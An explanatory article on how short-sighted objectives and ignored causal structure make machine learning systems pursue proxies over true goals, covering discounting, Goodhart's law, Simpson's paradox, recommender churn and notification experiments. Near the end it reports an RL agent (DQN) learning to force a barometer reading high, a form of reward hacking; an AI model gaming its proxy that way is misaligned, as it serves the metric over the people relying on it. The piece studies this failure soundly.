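# Short-sighted objectives and ignored causality as sources of misalignment in machine learning

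## What does it mean for a learning system to be short-sighted or blind to causes?

Machine learning systems improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. The adjustments are meant to raise or lower a number, such as an error rate, a count of clicks or a score from a human judge. That number seldom measures exactly what people want from the system. For example, a video service wants satisfied viewers but measures the hours they watch. If the number stops matching what people want, the system can keep improving its score while serving them worse, which researchers call misalignment.

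A learning system is short-sighted, or myopic, when its training counts only the effects that arrive soon. It is blind to causes when its training treats whatever correlates with success as a cause of success. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists both among the errors of machine learning. It mentions "myopic consideration of goals" only in passing but devotes much of its length to "ignoring causality".

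### True goals and proxies

The true goal is what the designers or users want, and usually nobody can measure it directly. A proxy is the measurable quantity that training improves instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples, such as people who care about education but measure test scores, or care about health but count steps. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue more broadly that any metric is just a proxy for what people care about. For instance, someone who wants to know about crime counts arrests.

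Optimising a proxy can help or harm depending on the starting point, as an example from Neth shows. Suppose two things matter, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises x alone. It ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a slight gain if it started from x = 2 and y = 2, where the true value is 4, but a clear loss if it started from x = 3 and y = 3, where the true value is 6.

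The example is based on a theorem that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). If the features of a situation compete for limited resources, and the proxy leaves some of them out, then maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth doubts that this alone is enough to show that proxies are harmful, because the lowest possible value may not be very low, in which case the optimiser cannot do much damage.

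### Reward, value and the horizon

In supervised learning, the most familiar form of machine learning, people give the system examples labeled with the right answers, such as a photograph labeled "cat" or a medical record labeled with a diagnosis. The system adjusts until its outputs fit the labels. Training treats each example separately, as if the system's answer to one had no effect on what came next.

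Reinforcement learning drops that simplification. Here an agent (the learning system) takes an action, the environment passes into a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Then it acts again. Because an action can open or close later opportunities, the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward. Reward and value often differ. For example, sitting in a dentist's chair has a low reward but, for most people, a high value.

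With a discount factor γ of 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is as short-sighted as possible. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, however late they arrive. For values in between, the discounted sum of a steady reward of 1 per step is 1/(1 − γ). This sum is used as the effective horizon, a rough count of the steps that matter. A γ of 0.5 gives a horizon of 2 steps, 0.875 gives 8, and 0.99 gives 100. Rewards lose weight gradually with delay, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its size. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead defines the effective horizon as the point by which half of the total weight has passed, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

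Small changes in the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) illustrates this with two forks in a path. At one fork, the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch leads to a reward of 200 four steps later. The discounted value of the later reward is 200γ⁴, which is 5.12 at γ = 0.4 and 12.5 at γ = 0.5, so the agent's choice switches from left to right somewhere between these settings.

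The other fork shows that a somewhat longer horizon can produce a worse choice than a shorter one. The left branch again pays 10, while the right branch pays nothing, then 50, then takes the 50 away. An agent with a very low γ goes left because it hardly counts the 50. An agent with a γ close to 1 also goes left, because it counts the loss almost as much as the gain. An agent with a γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 goes right and ends up with nothing, because it looks far enough ahead to be drawn by the gain but gives too little weight to the loss one step later.

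Designers set γ below 1 mostly because the distant future is noisy. The same action in the same state can lead to very different returns, and an agent that tries to learn from all of them learns slowly or not at all. Discounting reduces this noise. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents this as a trade-off in which discounting biases the objective, but practitioners accept the bias because training converges better.

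A shorter horizon can improve even the long-run score. Samiei, Precup and Masset had an agent gather 40 items, scattered in two clusters on a grid, and scored it by the total it collected. They tried ten discount factors, including γ = 1. The best was about 0.94 (a horizon of 16 steps) when the clusters were compact and about 0.97 (32 steps) when the items lay further apart. The best horizon also depended on the task. It was 128 steps in a different task, where a large prize vanished after a time limit.

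### A cut-off future is also a proxy

The discount factor changes what the agent works towards. Tang, Rowland and colleagues point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) that in most applications people want the undiscounted sum of rewards over the whole run. In many standard tasks with simulated robots, engineers train with γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, and then judge the robot over 1,000 steps. With that discount factor, a reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.00004.

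Raising γ to 0.999 would lift that weight to about 0.37, but according to Tang and colleagues this rarely works well. They suggest that the estimates may become noisier, or that the computed values of good and bad actions may become too close for the learner to tell apart. As a compromise, most working code computes values with the discount but drops the extra discounting that the theory prescribes for updates late in a run.

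The discounted return is a proxy in the same sense as a test score, because it stands in for something people want but find hard to optimise. Some proxies, in Neth's terms, leave out part of what matters, as a hard cut-off after 100 steps does by ignoring all later rewards. If early and late rewards draw on the same resources, the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also applies, and a perfect optimiser of the first 100 steps would leave as little as possible for the later ones. Other proxies, such as a return discounted with a γ between 0 and 1, include everything but get the weights wrong.

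Any fixed discount factor γ below 1 leaves some short-sightedness, because a better outcome can always be far enough away to count for less than a small immediate reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 10 that is 230 steps away.

Short-sightedness can come from the period a metric covers as well as from γ. Thomas and Uminsky observe that click rates and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than slow trends, so metrics tend to favour the short term before any learning begins. Their non-computing example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which used cross-selling (selling further products to existing customers) to measure long-term customer relationships. Employees under intense pressure to raise the figure opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. An agent with γ = 1 would have the same problem with this metric, because its total reward would not include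 the damage to customers' trust.

The timing of feedback can also make a learning system short-sighted. Suppose a person grades advice before anyone has followed it. The grade can reflect how sensible the advice sounds, and perhaps how well the grader expects it to work, but not how well it actually works. A longer horizon doesn't help, because no reward comes after the grade. Supervised learning has no discount factor, but it can be short-sighted in the same way if people attach the labels before the outcomes are known.

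### Seeing and setting

A hospital's records can illustrate causal blindness. In this table of invented patients, doctors gave a treatment to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| Cases | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (100) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild (100) | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All (200) | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

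Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both severe and mild cases, but less often overall (58% against 70%). The overall rates make the treatment look harmful because most treated patients were very ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, meaning a variable that influences two others. It affects both who gets treated and who recovers, which makes the two move together for a reason unrelated to the treatment's effect.

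How often patients recover after happening to receive a treatment is a different question from how often they would recover if someone set the treatment from outside, whatever their condition. Statisticians write the first as P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given that one observes X. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the resulting probability as P(Y | do(X)). *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that the distribution of interest to anyone choosing an action is P(Y | do(X)) rather than P(Y | X).

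The two answers use the same recovery rates and weight them differently. Observation weights them by the mix of patients who in fact got the treatment, 80 severe to 20 mild:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

An intervention on everybody would meet the mix of the whole hospital, which is half and half:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The same sum for leaving everyone untreated gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. So the treatment raises recovery from 55% to 70%, where the raw comparison had it falling from 70% to 58%. (Some training methods reweight their data to the same end.)

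Now suppose the hospital trains a model on these records to predict recovery using only whether each patient was treated. The model predicts recovery for 58% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones, and both predictions are accurate as long as the doctors keep to their habits. But if the hospital takes this as advice and stops treating, recoveries among 200 such patients fall from 128 to 110, whereas treating everyone would have raised them to 140. The model learned only from observation, so its predictions don't show the effect of changing who gets treated.

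Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and milder forms of it are common in textbooks. In Edward Simpson's numbers from 1951, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* reprints, 50% of people recover overall, with or without treatment. But treated people recover more often than untreated people among both men (61% versus 57%) and women (44% versus 40%).

Splitting the data by severity is right here because severity came before the treatment and influenced it, but splitting is not always right. If nurses had recorded severity a week later, the treatment might already have turned severe cases into mild ones, and a comparison within each group would hide part of the treatment's benefit. The table would look the same either way. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) works through a similar table to make the point that raw data do not settle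 a causal question without further assumptions about what influences what. A learning system that receives only the table cannot supply those assumptions.

### Where causal blindness sits

A learning system can ignore causality in one place by overlooking how the proxy is linked to the true goal. A thermometer is a good guide to a fever, but cooling the thermometer doesn't lower the fever. A proxy may predict the goal very well because the goal influences it, or because a third factor influences both. In either case, changing the proxy by any other means doesn't change the goal.

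The problem can also come from the training data. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of which entries in a medical record best predict a later stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, a benign breast lump and colonoscopies, which make no sense as risk factors. The records counted a stroke only if the patient had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

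A system can also go wrong by assuming that its outputs don't change the world. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Even if the model is correct, windmills slow the wind, and enough of them in one area will make the model's figures for that area wrong. Unlike the hospital, the planner can understand the existing data correctly and still make this mistake, by leaving out the effect of the windmills themselves.

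All of these are Goodhart effects, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for cases in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The term refers to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds. In the regressional kind, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest measurement errors. The extremal kind arises when optimisation leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The causal kind comes from intervening, as the planner and the hospital do. In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the metric for their own aims.

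*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and doubts that Goodhart's law was ever about the regressional kind. Neither criticism applies to the causal kind, which is the one relevant here. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi count causality among the central questions in stating the law formally.

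The causal kind involves intervening rather than selecting. A university that admits applicants with high grades is selecting, and it will get fairly good students even if grades are a rough measure. A teacher who alters grades to raise them is intervening, and the grades no longer indicate how much students have learned. Training can involve either. A designer who picks the best of several finished models by test score is selecting, while a deployed system that acts to raise its own metric is intervening.

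Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal Goodhart effects to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to "simple lack of foresight". The second reason connects short-sightedness with blindness to causes. Designers often pick an early measurement because it predicted the long-run result they wanted in past data. For example, customers who clicked a lot in their first week may have tended to stay for years. Once a system starts producing clicks, the old correlation is no longer evidence that customers will stay, and the measurement window is too short to show whether they do.

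## How does a short horizon lead a system to pursue the wrong thing?

An agent with a short horizon can learn its task perfectly and still do the wrong thing, because leaving out later rewards changes which action scores best. Suppose option A pays 1 at every step, while option B pays nothing for five steps and 2 at every step after that. Over 100 steps, A pays 100 and B pays 190. If the payments go on forever and the agent discounts them by γ, the two options are worth:

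A = 1/(1 − γ)

B = 2γ⁵/(1 − γ)

B is better only if γ⁵ is greater than 1/2, so γ must be above about 0.87. If B's rewards started after 50 steps instead of five, γ would have to be above 0.986.

| Discount factor γ | Value of A | Value of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 | A |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.8 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 | 190 | B |

An agent with γ = 0.8 chooses A because its designers gave it the wrong objective, so more data won't change its choice. Its estimates of A and B may already be exactly right, and a better learning algorithm would only make it choose A more reliably.

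In this example the short-sighted agent still earns about half of what it could have. The loss can be far worse if the later rewards are negative. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can earn 1 point with a greedy action or 0 with a patient one. A single greedy action triggers a penalty, which arrives after the steps that count in training. With ten steps and a penalty of 1,000, the greedy agent scores 10 in training and ends up at −990, while a patient agent ends up at 0. Because training doesn't count the penalty, its size has no effect on the agent's choice.

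A cut-off can also remove information an agent needs to choose well. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between two doors, walks down a corridor that looks the same either way, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end depending on the door. If training uses only short clips from the middle of the corridor, the two doors look equally good however many clips there are, because the clips leave out both the choice and its result. Training on short clips of longer recordings is common, and designers may not notice what the clips leave out.

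### Recommendations that drive people away

Recommender systems give a more realistic case, because people can leave. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) study a system that shows one item after another to a user it knows nothing about. The user likes or dislikes each item and leaves for good at the first dislike. The goal is to collect as many likes as possible before then.

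Their example has two equally common types of user and two categories of item. A user who likes each item with probability p gives an average of p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) likes before leaving, which produces the totals in this table.

| | Always show category 1 | Always show category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that type 1 likes an item | 95% | 79% |
| Chance that type 2 likes an item | 10% | 81% |
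| Chance that a new user likes the first item | 52.5% | 80% |
| Total likes from a type 1 user | 19.0 | 3.8 |
| Total likes from a type 2 user | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Average total | 9.6 | 4.0 |

A short-sighted system shows category 2, which a new user is much more likely to like. It keeps doing so even if it updates its guess about the user's type after every like. Type 2 users like category 2 slightly more often than type 1 users do, so each like makes type 2 a little more probable and category 1 a little less attractive. But showing category 1 from the start is the best policy and more than doubles the average number of likes.

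This becomes visible only over a fairly long horizon. Over the first eight recommendations, category 2 is still ahead, with 3.33 likes on average against 3.25. Category 1 takes the lead at the ninth.

Keinan and Ben-Porat also prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose half of users are type 1 and half are type 2, and both types like category 2 with probability 0.8, so always showing it brings in an average of 4 likes per user. Type 2 users never like category 1, while type 1 users like it with probability 8d/(1 + 8d), where d is any positive number. Always showing category 1 then brings in an average of 8d likes from each type 1 user, or 4d across all users, which is d times as many as the short-sighted policy. The short-sighted system never shows category 1, because a new user's chance of liking it is always below 50%, compared with 80% for category 2. For d = 100, though, the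 example needs people who like 800 items in a row on average, so the proof shows only that very large gaps are possible in theory.

The policy with the better long-run total, always showing category 1, is terrible for type 2 users. Nine out of ten of them leave after the first item, and their average falls from 4.3 likes to 0.1. With the numbers in the table, this policy gives the higher overall average even if type 2 users make up as much as 78% of the audience. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average number of likes per user "social welfare", but long-run engagement is not the same as every user's good. In this example, the short horizon lowers the average, but the harm to type 2 users comes from the decision to maximise an average.

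Short-sightedness does no harm if an action has no effect on what comes later. Lefebvre and Durand (2024) note in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a recommender system can safely treat each recommendation as a separate problem when the results of future recommendations don't depend on the current one. That condition fails here because one bad item ends the session. Short-sightedness matters less, however, as the system gets to know the user. Keinan and Ben-Porat show that once the system is nearly sure of the user's type, the best long-run choice is the item that type likes most, which is also the short-sighted choice.

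### Why engineers shorten the horizon anyway

Long-run results arrive late. Spotify, the audio streaming company, wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, point out that 60-day results never exist for newly released shows, which are the ones the system most needs to learn about. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, even a brief wait means making an enormous number of recommendations without feedback. Learning from clicks avoids the wait but has a cost, since Spotify's recommendations improved substantially when its engineers began to optimise for measures such as 60-day engagement. (Early signals can sometimes stand in for the late result, if they predict it well.)

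Even when the late results are available, it is hard to work out which of many earlier actions produced them, a problem called credit assignment. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve it in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps from four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving many cubes.

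Park and colleagues blame errors that accumulate. Many methods estimate the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one, so a mistake near the end of a task passes back through every earlier step. They demonstrated this with an artificial combination lock of up to 4,096 positions. At each position, the agent must remember which of two actions is right, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. As the lock grew longer, a method that learned from one step at a time got worse faster than one that learned from 64. The errors were also larger at positions further from the end.

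Their remedy shortens the chain of estimates and doesn't require a short-sighted goal. Both methods had the same best solution in the lock task, with γ set to 1. Nidadala and Guthi class such multi-step methods as risky, but their proofs are about learners that get no information from beyond a fixed window. The 64-step method adds an estimate of everything that comes after its 64 steps, so it can still account for a late penalty.

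A different argument for short horizons applies when data are scarce. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon, how far ahead the results matter to the designers, from the planning horizon, how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses. The agent uses data to estimate where each action leads, then works out the best policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) as if those estimates were exact.

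With a planning discount factor (γ) of 0, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors in its estimates of where actions lead don't affect its choice. As γ rises, the choice depends more on those estimates, and more policies can be optimal. A problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 possible policies. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one of them can be optimal at γ = 0, but at least 256 can be at a γ close enough to 1. With so many candidates and so little data, the agent may overfit, picking a policy that looks good only because of chance errors in its estimates.

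Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning with γ instead of the true γ_eval is no more than:

R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n]

R_max is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with poor estimates, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Their sum is usually smallest at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rises as data accumulate.

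The formula is too loose for choosing a value of γ. With γ_eval = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 times the largest reward, yet at γ = 0.9 the first term alone allows a loss of 90 times that reward. So Jiang and colleagues ran experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions. For each problem, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs, and evaluated every plan at γ_eval = 0.99. The best planning discount factor averaged at most about 0.65, a horizon of under three steps instead of 100. It rose with the amount of data in almost every problem.

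Those random problems probably favour short planning. Each action leads at random to one of five of the ten states, so the effects of any single choice soon fade, and the problems contain no deliberate traps such as a delayed penalty. But a similar pattern appeared in a harder task, in which a robot explores a map looking for valuable rocks. The robot had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of futures. Planning a moderate number of steps ahead worked best, and the best number of steps grew as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

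Reasons to plan over a short horizon do not justify judging the results over a short period. Jiang and colleagues always scored their agents by the full evaluation horizon. They also showed that designers can find a good planning horizon by testing several values of γ on held-out data and scoring each by γ_eval. If a company both plans and measures success over a short horizon, this procedure cannot reveal that the horizon is too short.

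### Notifications and the length of a test

Phone notifications are a good test of these ideas because the best policy for a short-sighted system is obviously to send every one. A person might open a notification that arrives but can't open one that doesn't, so sending always has the higher immediate reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) describes how frequent notifications may bring people back within hours but, over a week or more, can tire them out or lead them to switch notifications off.

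O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran a 33-day experiment on this at Twitter, described in *Should I send this notification?*. Some users got every notification the system selected for them, up to a daily limit. Others got only those allowed by a long-term policy, which maximised the number of notifications a user would open over time, giving less weight to later ones. The comparison group had Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification if the predicted chance of the user opening it was high enough.

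The long-term policy relied on past data in which people were more likely to open a notification after opening several in a row, and less likely after ignoring several. This pattern might mean that good notifications build trust, but it might also be a coincidence. For example, someone who opens notifications only at weekends would show the same pattern whatever Twitter sent. Because the old data couldn't show which explanation was right, O'Brien and colleagues tried several guesses at how much of the pattern was causal. With a guess of zero, the long-term policy would have gone back to sending everything.

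The table gives the results relative to Twitter's existing rule. The open rate is the share of notifications that people opened.

| Policy | Change in daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | none | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | +2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Long-term, 20% causal | +2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
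| Long-term, 40% causal | none | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Long-term, 60% causal | +1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues present the 20% version as the best because it sent fewer notifications than the existing rule, with a higher open rate and slightly more daily users. But sending everything brought in more daily users than any long-term version. It also seems to have produced more opened notifications in total. Multiplying the number sent by the open rate gives a rise of about 3% for sending everything with the usual daily limit, and about 2% for the best long-term version. The share of users who kept notifications switched on did not change significantly under any policy.

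So the experiment doesn't show that short-sightedness reduced engagement. The short horizon explains why the system would send everything, but 33 days may have been too few for the damage to appear, and the daily limit prevented the most excessive sending. According to industry participants in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), changes to the ranking of social media posts take about a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily users. If notifications work similarly, the Twitter test would have measured only about half the effect.

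The choice of metric also matters. Opening a notification makes someone a daily active user, so counting daily active users directly rewards interruptions, whether or not people want them. The open rate has the opposite bias, because a system can raise it by holding back the notifications people are least likely to open. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even a long-run count of opened notifications isn't the true goal, since people may open one and get nothing from it.

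Counting opens can also credit a notification with a visit that would have happened anyway. Meta (2022) observed that many active Instagram users would have seen the stories in a daily digest notification even if they hadn't received it. A longer horizon wouldn't correct this, because the mistake is about what caused the visit. Meta therefore used causal methods to look for people whose activity didn't depend on the notifications. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a later system, which varies the notifications each person gets, sent fewer notifications and raised engagement rates. Like Twitter's open rate, an engagement rate can rise without an increase in total engagement.

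A longer test at Facebook gives clearer evidence about the time window. For a random group of users, the company removed most of the quality terms from the formula that ranked their posts. These terms push down material such as clickbait, headlines that attract clicks and then disappoint. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that after two years the group was less active overall than other users, and that the clickbait terms were among those that mattered most. The final measure was still activity, so Facebook could detect the harm by waiting longer, without switching to a more high-minded metric.

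Other companies seem to have had similar experiences. Participants in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of industry practice, often found that higher-quality posts had lower predicted engagement, but they generally believed that giving weight to quality made people more likely to keep using a platform in the long run. A company that compared ranking formulas over only a few days could therefore easily choose the one that loses users over time.

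### When the metric is wrong from the start

A system can also give people things they don't want even when no delay is involved. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, when Twitter ranked posts by how likely a user was to respond to them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. For each person, the researchers collected the ten top-ranked posts and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

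Posts from the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much posts normally vary). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers preferred the recent political posts to the political posts the ranking chose, by 0.18, but across all posts they slightly preferred the engagement ranking, by 0.06. So the mismatch between engagement and what people said they wanted was mainly in political posts.

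The posts and the answers both came from a single moment, so a short time window can't explain this mismatch. The only difference was between predicting a response and asking for an opinion. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a longer horizon that still counted time spent might well favour the same posts. The study can't show whether the effects on users last, or whether the ranking gradually changes what people write and whom they follow.

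Milli and colleagues also tried a different metric, selecting the ten posts each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The engagement ranking had picked about half of the 20 posts, so there may have been few friendly posts from opponents to include. Someone's opinion of a post just after reading it is also still a short-term measure, like an on-the-spot rating of a chatbot's answer.

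## Why does a good predictor of the goal fail once a system acts on it?

People tend to respond to posts they like, so responses can predict satisfaction fairly well and still be a poor thing to maximise. The same is true of any proxy that moves together with the true goal without producing it. A barometer is a simple case. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the coming weather, which a causal graph shows with arrows from causes to effects:

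reading ← pressure → weather

Suppose that high and low pressure are equally common and that the reading matches the pressure 90% of the time. Sun follows high pressure 90% of the time, and rain follows low pressure equally often. After a high reading, the pressure is high with a probability of 90%, so the reading predicts sun well:

P(sun | high reading) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Now suppose someone forces the needle to "high". The pressure no longer determines the reading, so the arrow between them disappears from the graph. The arrow from pressure to weather stays, and the pressure is high as often as it was before:

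P(sun | do(high reading)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

In this simple example of causal Goodhart, the chance of sun is the same as on any other day, and the barometer no longer gives any information about it.

Pushing a proxy does work if the proxy is a cause of the goal. Watering correlates with plant growth, and watering a dry plant makes it grow. But a correlation doesn't show which way the arrows run, and it can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the quality of an article attracts clicks and satisfies readers, while each click also slightly lowers satisfaction, with everything measured as a difference from the average:

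clicks = quality + chance

satisfaction = quality − 0.1 × clicks

If quality and chance vary equally and independently, each extra click in past data goes with 0.5 more quality and therefore 0.4 more satisfaction. A system that gets an extra click with a more exciting headline doesn't change the quality, so satisfaction falls by 0.1.

The outcome also depends on where in the graph the system intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish setting the metric directly, as in forcing the needle, from two less obvious cases. In the first, the system intervenes on a step between the goal and the metric. An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading, so a drug that only lowers the temperature improves the reading without treating the infection. In the second, the system intervenes on a shared cause. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two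 different tests may both rise, but one score then becomes a worse guide to the other. The pupils may still be better off, so a weaker correlation doesn't always mean a worse result.

Selection can weaken a correlation harmlessly too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and consider only cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold. If both parts follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, raising the threshold keeps raising the average goal, even though the correlation among the selected cases falls towards zero. For example, if the goal has twice the variance of the discrepancy and is unrelated to it, the goal eventually rises by about two-thirds of a unit for each unit added to the threshold. Forcing a barometer adds only to the discrepancy, so the goal gains nothing. (Selection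 isn't always harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which extreme discrepancies are common and go with low values of the goal, so that selecting for the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.)

Models that only make predictions can have the same problem, because their training data have a causal structure too. Majka and colleagues distinguish three such structures: ordinary confounding, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade they adapt from earlier work. Each includes a true goal, a proxy and the input features the model learns from, and some include hidden variables. They conclude that a model trained without regard to this structure can be misaligned with the true goal.

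### The dog and the barometer

An agent that learns by acting can push the proxy and see what happens, so it might avoid this mistake. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) tests this with a simulated dog that wants to go for a walk. The dog sees the current weather and a barometer reading, each with two possible values, but it can't see the air pressure, which determines the next period's weather. The probabilities are the same as in the barometer example above.

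In each period the dog can wait, press a button on the barometer, leave with a coat or leave without one. Pressing the button makes the next reading high whatever the pressure is. Leaving ends the game. The dog loses 1 point each time it waits or presses the button, and its score for the walk is as follows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| With a coat | 4 | −8 |
| Without a coat | −8 | 8 |

Ashton trained two standard algorithms with their default settings, ten times each. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the value of each action and learns from random samples of its stored past experience, a technique called experience replay. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one strategy from data gathered while following another. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is on-policy, so it learns only from data gathered with its current strategy. As a check, Ashton also trained both with the pressure visible.

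| Algorithm | Pressure | Strategy learned | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | visible | wait for high pressure (10 of 10 runs) | 5.39 |
| A2C | visible | wait for high pressure (7 runs), leave at once in suitable clothes (3 runs) | 4.80 |
| DQN | hidden | press the button if the reading is low (10 of 10 runs) | 2.05 |
| A2C | hidden | wait for a high reading (10 of 10 runs) | 4.15 |

The probabilities explain the last two scores. Leaving without a coat after a real high reading earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. A dog that waits for such a reading waits one period on average, so it earns about 4.12. A dog that presses the button also earns 5.12 in the half of games that start with a high reading. In the other half, it loses 1 point by pressing and then leaves with a 50% chance of sun, which earns nothing on average. Overall, it averages (5.12 − 1)/2 = 2.06. Even leaving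 at once, with a coat if the reading is low, would earn more, at about 3.48.

Ashton then made the pressure stay the same from one period to the next 75% of the time. DQN again learned to press the button in all ten runs, and its mean reward fell to 0.87, compared with 3.58 for A2C. When pressure persists, a low reading is a warning about the weather in the period after next, and a dog that presses the button replaces that warning with a meaningless high reading. By Ashton's probabilities, the dog then leaves without a coat when the chance of sun is only 34%.

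### Replayed data or missing memory?

Ashton suspects that replay and off-policy learning caused the failure. DQN's stored experience doesn't include the previous action, so it mixes walks that followed a real high reading with walks that followed a forced one. The good results after real readings then make the forced ones look better than they are.

Ashton's results partly support a rival explanation, that the dog couldn't remember pressing the button. When the pressure was visible, DQN found the best strategy every time using the same replay and off-policy learning, so those features do no harm by themselves. In the version where pressure doesn't persist, a dog that could see its last action as well as the reading would have all the useful information about its next walk. But A2C had no memory either and never learned to press the button, so the missing memory can't be the whole explanation.

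DQN and A2C also differ in how they value actions, which may matter more than replay. In its standard form, DQN values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the agent's next observation. Pressing and waiting each lose the agent 1 point, but pressing always leads to a high reading, while waiting does so only half the time. So DQN rates pressing above waiting whenever it rates high readings above low ones, regardless of where the data came from. A2C usually adds up the rewards it receives over several steps. Ashton's games are short, so a poor reward for walking counts directly against the press that came before it.

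The mix of stored data still affects whether pressing looks better than leaving in a coat, which earns 1.84 points on average after a low reading. With Ashton's discount factor of 0.95, DQN estimates a higher value for pressing only if fewer than about 42% of the high readings in its data are forced. If the dog always pressed after a low reading, 50% of its high readings would be forced. Replay could therefore have kept the estimated value of pressing above that of leaving in a coat by supplying older data, in which more of the high readings were real.

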